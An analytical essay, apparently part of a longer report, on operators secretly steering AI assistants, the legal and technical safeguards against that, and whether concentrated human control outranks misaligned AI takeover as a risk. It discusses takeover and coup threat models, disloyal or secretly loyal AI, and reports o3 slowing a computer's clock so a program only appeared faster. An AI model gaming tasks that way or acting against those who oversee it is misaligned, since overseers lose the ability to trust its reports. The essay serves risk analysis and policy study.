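If a government relies on one company's AI for advice, that company could mislead it. Forethought recommends buying AI for critical work from several independent providers. If each of three AI advisers has a 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least two are is only 0.7%, so officials who follow the majority are much less likely to be misled than those who rely on one adviser. This calculation doesn't hold if all three advisers are built on the same model or trained on the same slanted data.

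Weapons are different because one disloyal system can do harm by itself. Using three suppliers instead of one raises the chance that at least one is compromised from 5% to 14%. A compromised supplier would then control a smaller share of the force, but Davidson warns that even 10% might be enough for a coup. Several suppliers would help only if the loyal systems could resist the disloyal ones. Forethought adds that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup, a rule that would restrain a head of state as well as a company.

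Having several suppliers also makes a government less dependent on any one company's consent. The Pentagon was able to cut off Anthropic partly because other developers were willing to accept the Pentagon's terms.

### Portable memory and models at home

Portability makes switching easier by letting users export their chats and stored notes in a form a rival assistant can read. The EU's data protection law already lets people export personal data they have given a company, but regulators' guidance excludes conclusions the company has drawn from it. Under that guidance, a tenant could probably export two years of messages but not the assistant's notes about the tenant's politics. China's new rules on companion services require operators to let users copy and delete their chat histories.

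People switch operators only over problems they notice, so portability works best in combination with outside tests. Portability also creates a privacy risk, since a single exported file might contain a person's medical worries, salary and quarrels. A thief could use the file for blackmail, and a manipulative app could persuade people to hand it over.

Running an open-weight model at home removes the operator. The developer's original slant remains, but researchers can study the fixed copy for years, whereas they can no longer query Grok 3. A government could ban such models but would find it hard to remove every copy. The main obstacle is inconvenience, because home models need suitable hardware and are usually weaker than the ones in popular apps.

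### What the law covers

Most laws and bills on chatbots protect children or people in distress. None of those in the table directly addresses an operator that secretly steers adults on politics.

| Law or bill | Whom it mainly protects | Hidden political steering |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban on harmful manipulation | Everyone | Only if it causes significant harm |
| EU rules on general-purpose models | Everyone | Possibly, for the most capable models |
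| California's companion chatbot law | Minors and people at risk of suicide | Not covered |
| China's rules on human-like AI | Companion users, especially minors and the elderly | Bans emotional manipulation but imposes the state's political limits |
| US bills on children and chatbots | Minors | Not covered |

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems from using subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the technique also leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Hidden steering is deceptive, but the other conditions would be hard to prove. Its average effect in the eight-week experiment was so small that a court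 could rarely conclude it had changed a particular person's vote.

On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's separate rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A voluntary code of practice from 2025, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed, lists harmful manipulation of large populations among the risks that developers of the most capable models should assess. This comes closer than any of the other laws to addressing an operator's influence over society, but it relies heavily on each company's assessment of its own model, which is a poor way to catch a company that deliberately uses its model to manipulate people.

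California's companion chatbot law, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators to tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Operators must also try to keep sexual content from users they know are minors, and must remind those users every three hours to take a break. None of these requirements prevents an operator from slanting every answer about a political issue such as rent caps.

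China's rules on anthropomorphic AI services took effect on July 15, 2026 (Economic Information Daily, *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect*, 2026). According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), providers may not encourage emotional dependence, use emotional manipulation to push users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests, or offer minors a virtual partner or relative. They must make it easy to end a conversation and, after two hours of continuous use, remind users who show signs of excessive dependence about the time. They also need a safety assessment before launch and another when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

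The rules do not cover work assistants or services that answer factual questions, so they would not apply to much of the steering described in earlier sections. The largest fine is only about $30,000, although regulators can also shut a service down.

Much of the legislative activity on chatbot safety in the United States is in the states. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counted nearly 100 state bills by August and warned that conflicting rules could burden companies without protecting children. In Congress, Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced the SAFE KIDS Act in June (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026). In July, Senators Kim and Husted introduced a bill that would require parental safeguards and ban romantic conversations between chatbots and children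 (News 12, *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots*, 2026).

The House has passed a package of child safety bills, and a Senate committee has advanced four proposals of its own, some of which cover chatbots (Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). Any bills Congress has not passed will lapse when its new term begins in early January 2027.

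A broader Senate draft from September would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Whether it would cover the use of AI to steer politics would depend on how a final law defined harm.

### Warnings to users

People can also protect themselves if they know what an assistant might be doing. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a four-sentence warning that AI models can sound confident while being wrong or one-sided, and that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans then talked to a model that tried to change their views, on housing policy in one and on a range of political questions in the other.

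The warning cut the change in people's views by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 59%). Also telling people which side the model would argue for made no clear further difference. Their general trust in AI fell by less than one point on a 100-point scale, a drop that could be due to chance. A short warning can therefore make people more careful without turning them against AI in general.

Participants saw the warning just before a conversation, and Orchinik and Rand measured their opinions immediately afterwards. Nobody knows whether people would remember the warning when they asked about a rent cap a month later, or become so used to a permanent notice that they ignored it. The experiments also tested only open arguments from the models, and an omission is harder to resist than a one-sided argument. The warning might also make people resist accurate information, such as a correction of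 a conspiracy theory, but the experiments did not test this.

An operator that steers its users has no reason to show them such a warning. Schools, libraries and election offices could deliver it instead, and a law could require the app to show it. Even if people could resist hidden steering as easily as open argument, the warning would leave about half of the steering's effect in place.

### When safeguards shift the danger

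The main objection to stronger state oversight is that a regulator with the power to remove a slant may also be able to impose one. In China's rules for AI companions, for example, the article that forbids emotional manipulation also forbids content that violates "socialist core values", so a companion that defended a banned political movement would break the same rule as one that exploited a lonely user. In a democracy, officials who could block an unsafe model might use that power to threaten a company whose assistant criticized them.

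Officials would also have to decide what counts as a fair answer. Metaxa and Engler point out that neutrality and accuracy can conflict, and cite research in which training models to be truthful gave them a left-leaning bias. Requiring an assistant to treat both parties equally might therefore make it less accurate, but if the government required accuracy instead, officials would have to decide which disputed claims are true.

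Procedural rules avoid much of this problem. A law can require companies to publish their prompts, keep records of changes and admit several independent auditors without specifying what an assistant should tell people about rent caps. Courts can enforce these duties without judging the politics of an answer. A company could still publish a partisan prompt without breaking any rule, but its users would at least know about it.

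Open weights don't depend on a regulator, but they spread dangerous abilities along with power. Anyone with a copy of the model can train away its refusals, and the developer cannot recall it if people later use it for cyberattacks or to help make a biological weapon. These risks grow as models become more capable, but most people need only a moderately good model to get independent advice.

Developers could therefore publish models that are a year or so behind the best. These would be good enough to give a tenant a second opinion, and researchers would have time to learn what the newer models can do before anyone released them. But this would do much less to prevent a coup by a few people who kept the best AI to themselves. Forethought suggests sharing the strongest systems among several independent institutions instead. That would prevent exclusive control without giving everyone a copy,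 but someone would still have to choose the institutions.

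## Is concentrated control the main risk from AI?

Tom Davidson, who worked on Forethought's coup research, considers AI-enabled coups about as important as a takeover by misaligned AI, and much more neglected. Other researchers worry much less about a few people controlling AI than about nobody controlling it. They disagree partly about the facts and partly about what makes a risk the "main" one.

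| If "main" means | A plausible candidate | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Likeliest | Fraud, discrimination and loss of privacy | They already happen every day |
| Soonest | The same everyday harms, then hidden steering | Operators already have the means |
| Worst | Takeover by misaligned AI | It could kill everyone |
| Hardest to undo | Misaligned takeover, or a regime with an obedient AI army | Nobody could remove those in charge |
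| Most neglected | Concentrated control | Only a few dozen people work on it |

Analysts often compare risks by multiplying likelihood by severity. As an invented example, suppose a takeover by misaligned AI has a 5% chance of happening and would destroy everything people value about the future, which gives it a score of 0.05. Suppose also that lasting control by a human elite has a 10% chance. It would score 0.04 and rank second if it destroyed 40% of that value, but it would score 0.06 and rank first if it destroyed 60%. Nobody can measure how much of the future's value a dictatorship would destroy, so two careful people can rank the dangers in opposite orders.

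The 5% is just as open to dispute. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* cites a survey in which AI researchers' median estimate for an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, was just over 5%. It also cites Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research led to today's AI, who puts the chance of extinction from AI within 30 years at 10–20%. If the chance of misaligned takeover were 20%, elite control that destroyed 40% of the future's value would have to be at least 50% likely to be as large a risk.

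### What experts rank highest

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports how 272 experts rated 24 AI risks in late 2025. The experts answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and could revise their ratings over three rounds. They placed the centralization of power among the five most severe risks of the next five years, along with dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, and false information. It was also one of only five risks to which they gave a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 even if companies and governments took practical precautions.

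So concern about concentrated power extends beyond a few specialists. But the survey defined a catastrophe broadly, as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. 80,000 Hours estimates that COVID-19 cost over $10 trillion, so an event with a hundredth of that economic damage would count. Saeri and colleagues also note that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million, in which case their scale understates this danger.

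The categories also overlap. "Dangerous capabilities" covers deception, persuasion and weapons design, whether a person or a misaligned AI uses them. A coup by a company's leaders could count as either dangerous capabilities or centralized power, so the survey cannot show which of the two dangers is larger.

### Ordinary motives and obedient machines

The case for treating concentrated control as the main risk rests on very few assumptions about AI. A misaligned takeover requires an AI system to develop its own goals and pursue them successfully against human resistance, whereas an elite needs only AI that obeys it, and many people throughout history have wanted power. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Carvalho describes the pressing problem as one of humans against humans, and suggests that oligarchy or tyranny might not be much better than the disasters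 people fear from AI itself. Carvalho presents this as an unlikely extreme.

Solving the alignment problem would not remove the danger of concentrated control and could make it worse. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes a dilemma in which misaligned human-level AI may take power from everyone, while aligned AI gives the people who control it more power than anyone has ever had, and probably more than any human can be trusted with.

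In *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) assume that AI systems are aligned and ask what could still go wrong. One of their examples is a government that rents a model because it cannot build its own. The developer's rules about what the model will discuss or refuse then apply inside government offices, although no voter chose them. The United States already has leverage over countries that rely on its GPS satellites, but it can only threaten to cut them off, while a model's developer can also influence how officials think about a policy.

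They also worry that people who consult the same model will make the same mistakes. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed that a majority can be right much more often than its individual members if they judge independently. Suppose 101 people vote on a question that has a right answer, and each is right 60% of the time. The majority is right about 98% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 60% of the time if they all copy one assistant that is right 60% of the time. Someone who wanted the group to choose the wrong answer would then need to corrupt only that assistant.

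Several of the paper's other examples involve no elite. In one, a flood of AI-written comments overwhelms a public agency. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues make a good case that aligned models are not enough to protect a society, but they do not rank concentrated control above the other dangers.

### Means and opportunity

The argument also requires an elite to be able to take and keep power. Operators can already slant what more than a billion people read, but nobody can yet run a country without human workers and soldiers. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047, but a 50% chance that it would automate all human occupations only by 2116. The 69-year gap suggests the researchers' answers depended heavily on the wording. They also answered before the advances of 2026, so both dates may be too late.

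Competition makes concentration more likely, and Carvalho describes how politics could add to it. In this scenario, governments that want growth and fear foreign rivals give AI companies their own, looser rules. This helps the companies take over much of the energy industry, logistics and other sectors, and they then partner with the state because of national security concerns. They could punish a country or a competitor by cutting off its access to AI. Carvalho accepts that this depends on how hard it is for others to catch up with the best models. Open-weight models are currently only some months behind, so there is good reason to doubt this part of the scenario for now.

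### What an elite's rule would cost

80,000 Hours argues that we should expect a heavy loss if an elite took power permanently. People willing to seize power often have other bad qualities, and even well-meaning rulers would have little reason to consider anyone else's interests once nobody could remove them. A small group might also make its moral mistakes permanent. For example, slavery might still be legal everywhere if a Roman elite had gained that kind of power.

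Concentrated control might also turn out well. AI might create so much wealth that rulers could make everyone richer than today's billionaires at little cost to themselves. A ruler whom nobody could overthrow would not need to silence critics to stay in power, though some would do it out of spite. Some rulers might have taken power reluctantly, to stop a dangerous AI race.

80,000 Hours finds these hopes unconvincing, but the case for a heavy loss also relies largely on intuition. In *new 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, a post announcing the organisation's article, the writer admits to being persuaded mostly by common sense and an aesthetic dislike of a world with one dominant actor. Davidson has argued that one person taking over the world might be even worse than an AI doing so. That could be true if the ruler were cruel enough, or if a world run by AI still contained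 things worth valuing.

How long the regime lasted could matter more than how cruel it was. A dictatorship that fell after 50 years would be dreadful for the people who lived under it, but it would take little from a future that might last many thousands of years. Someone who gives future generations the same weight as people alive today will therefore assign a 40% loss only to a regime that is likely to be permanent, while someone who cares mainly about people alive today could assign a large loss to one that lasted a single lifetime.

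### The argument from neglect

80,000 Hours, a careers adviser, ranks problems by how much good an extra person could do, multiplying each problem's scale by how solvable and how neglected it is. Its *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025) added AI-enabled power grabs near the top. The organisation wrote that it might be even more important for people to consider working on power grabs than on AI takeover, because so few people were working on power grabs, but that the problem might also turn out to be less pressing than it seemed. A later guide ranked loss of control of AI first, concentration of power second and engineered pandemics third, and called them nearly tied.

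The guide estimates that about 1,000 people research AI alignment and control, while only tens focus on preventing AI from concentrating power. As of September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of just one public round of grants for work on power concentration, worth $4 million.

Suppose the good an extra person can do is proportional to a danger's score divided by the number of people already working on it. With 1,000 people working on misalignment, the result is 0.05/1,000, or 0.00005. With 30 working on concentrated control, it is 0.04/30, or about 0.0013, which is 27 times as much. Even if concentrated control scored only 0.005, the extra person would do about three times as much good there as on misalignment. An extra person can therefore do more good by working on the smaller danger if far fewer people already work on it.

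But the figure of 30 leaves out judges, competition lawyers, journalists and election officials, who work to limit concentrated power in general. If their efforts were worth as much as another 1,000 specialists, an extra person would do slightly more good working on misalignment. The calculation also assumes that the two problems are equally solvable. 80,000 Hours advises most people only to bear concentrated power in mind for now, because clumsy efforts could give ambitious leaders the idea of seizing power or prompt rivals to do so before someone else does.

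Misalignment also has too few researchers working on it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says the risk of AI takeover is substantial and remains much more neglected than it should be.

The agreement between Davidson and 80,000 Hours is also weaker evidence than it appears, because 80,000 Hours and Forethought share an author, Hadshar, and a founder, William MacAskill.

### If nobody can control the AI

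People who consider misalignment the main risk think that anyone who tried to rule through a superhuman AI would probably lose control of it. Suppose a president orders such a system to keep the country peaceful. If it followed the order literally, it might lock everyone indoors. To do what the president meant, it would have to weigh thousands of things the president never mentioned, and small errors could be disastrous in a system powerful enough to run a country. Making an AI reliably serve one person would therefore require solving most of the alignment problem, and without a solution the president would lose power along with everyone else.

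Current models already sometimes do something other than what people ask for. When someone asked OpenAI's o3 to make a program run faster, it slowed the computer's clock so that the program only appeared faster, according to 80,000 Hours. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, believe that alignment is basically impossible with anything like current methods and that people should stop building generally capable AI.

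Whether concentrated control ranks above misalignment as a risk depends heavily on whether Yudkowsky and Soares are right. Let *m* be the chance that misaligned AI takes over, with total loss. Let *q* be the chance that an elite gains lasting control if that does not happen, and *L* the share of the future's value that would then be lost. Concentrated control has the higher expected loss when (1 − *m*)*qL* > *m*. If *m* is 5%, *qL* must exceed about 0.053, which a 15% chance of losing 40% would satisfy. If *m* is 25%, *qL* must exceed one third. If *m* is 50% or more, concentrated control cannot rank first whatever *q* and *L* are, so anyone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares must put misalignment first on this measure.

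People can gain a lot of power from AI they control imperfectly. Musk shifted many of Grok's answers, though he could not make them all match his opinions. AI also doesn't have to be nearly as capable for surveillance, censorship and policing as it would to take over the world, so an elite could entrench itself years before anyone built a system that might overthrow it.

Hadshar argues that concentrated power deserves more attention, but doesn't dismiss misalignment. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Hadshar's 2023 review of the evidence, which found it hard to be extremely confident either that misaligned AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. If that is still true, nobody should be very confident about whether misalignment or concentrated power is the main risk.

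### Could concentration make people safer?

80,000 Hours lists three possible benefits of concentration among the main arguments against trying to prevent it. A single developer would have no rivals to race against and could take more time over safety. Great powers could not go to war with each other if one country held all the power. Terrorists would find it harder to get help with biological weapons if only one organisation had the most capable AI.

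If elite control would destroy 40% of the future's value, raising its chance by 10 percentage points lowers the future's expected value by 0.04. This is worthwhile only if it also cuts the chance of a misaligned takeover by more than 4 points, from 5% to below 1%. If elite control would destroy 60%, the loss is 0.06, and even eliminating a 5% risk of takeover would not make up for it. But someone who put that risk at 25% might reasonably hope to cut it by 5 or 10 points. People who think a misaligned takeover is most likely therefore have the best reason to accept some concentration.

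Concentrating power could easily fail to bring the expected benefit, because the attempt could make a misaligned takeover more likely. Rivals who expected to lose everything would take bigger gambles. Coup leaders would have to trust AI with enormous power and could have few people supervise it, since most people would oppose the coup. 80,000 Hours thinks it is unclear whether concentration would reduce or increase the other dangers overall. It also points out that some safeguards work against both misalignment and concentration. For instance, an audit for hidden goals might find either that an AI is secretly loyal to a chief executive or that it has developed an aim of its own.

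People who worry most about misuse by criminals, terrorists or hostile states face a sharper trade-off, because they have reason to keep dangerous models in a few hands. People who worry about elites want capable AI to be widely available.

*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments about AI risk, found eight speakers who thought the danger came from human misuse rather than from AI acting on its own. It classed them as optimists because they regarded AI as a tool that people direct. Seven speakers on the pessimistic side feared that concentrated AI would let a few organisations or states control whole populations. Both groups saw humans as the source of the danger, but they disagreed about how severe the harm could be.

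Four other speakers, also on the optimistic side, thought the real risk was that AI would amplify social and economic harms such as unemployment and inequality. This view has the most direct evidence, because people already suffer from fraud, discrimination and invasions of privacy that involve AI. Ranking these harms first is less convincing if more weight is given to rare disasters or future generations. Inequality can also lead to concentrated control.

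### Slow institutions and the chance of recovery

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but to transform society only as fast as people and organisations can change. For example, AI may find new drugs quickly, but clinical trials still take years. A would-be ruler would face similar delays, because an army has to test robots, buy them and learn to use them before anyone can seize power with them. Kapoor and colleagues also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which would make it hard for any group to keep the best AI to itself.

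Two of the three had earlier argued, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, that AI is better compared to electricity or the internet than to a superintelligent species. The newer essay nevertheless says institutions need serious reform and calls society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

Some people go further and expect societies to adapt without deliberate intervention, as they did to the printing press and the internet. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reply that with AI, societies may have only years to make adjustments that used to take decades. The evidence on speed is mixed. Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents, and conclude that agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. But OpenAI's agents completed far more of the company's shorter research tasks in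 October 2026 than in March.

Even very concentrated control would not by itself be a permanent catastrophe. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) say that humanity is permanently disempowered only if it loses meaningful influence over civilization's direction and has no realistic way to regain it. They want separate evidence for each step toward that outcome. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a few people gain control of the best AI, a 50% chance that they then use it to seize political power, and a 50% chance that rivals, courts and the public then fail to reverse this. The chance of lasting elite rule is then 10%. Evidence for the first step alone supports only the 40% chance that a few people control the best AI, which is a much less severe outcome.

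This is a fair demand, and it applies equally to misaligned takeover, which also requires several things to go wrong. But a society cannot wait for conclusive evidence that it would fail to recover, because it would have that evidence only after failing.

### The narrower claim about companions

Most of these arguments concern the broad claim that people who control advanced AI could gain lasting power by some route, such as force or wealth. A narrower claim is that they could gain it by influencing people through AI companions and assistants.

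In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), Beth Barnes guessed that persuasion as a separate problem was perhaps a tenth as large a threat as standard alignment failures. But Barnes added that it might be just as reasonable to say that persuasion across society would play a significant part in about a quarter of catastrophes resembling alignment failures, so the two risks overlap. Barnes also warned that people tend to exaggerate threats of this kind, as they probably had with social media, and asked for a higher standard of evidence.

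Later experiments give little reason to raise this estimate. An AI that argues openly can be very persuasive, but most of the effect fades, and eight weeks of hidden steering barely changed people's views. Nobody has run such an experiment on people with long-standing AI companions, so the estimate could be too low for them. The estimate is not evidence against the broad claim, because Barnes did not compare misalignment with coups or with governments that depend on AI companies for revenue.

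The risk of misaligned superintelligence is a strong objection to the broad claim but a weak one to the narrow claim, because a company can slant what an AI companion says with today's models. Slow institutions also protect people less from a slanted companion than from a coup, since an operator can change a companion's instructions in minutes, while an army might take years to adopt new weapons.

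The arguments from neglect and permanence, however, mainly support the broad claim. Many researchers already study AI persuasion. People whose opinions an assistant has shifted can also change their minds again, but they could not vote out a ruler with an obedient army.

Companions could still help an elite gain power by other means, for instance by keeping voters calm while it took control of the courts. Suppose this raised the chance of lasting elite rule from 10% to 12%. At a 40% loss, the extra 2 points would add 0.008, about a sixth of the score for misaligned takeover. Companions would have to add 12.5 points to match misaligned takeover. No experiment so far suggests an influence that large, but researchers have measured opinions and small actions, such as signing petitions, rather than whether people would resist a seizure of power.
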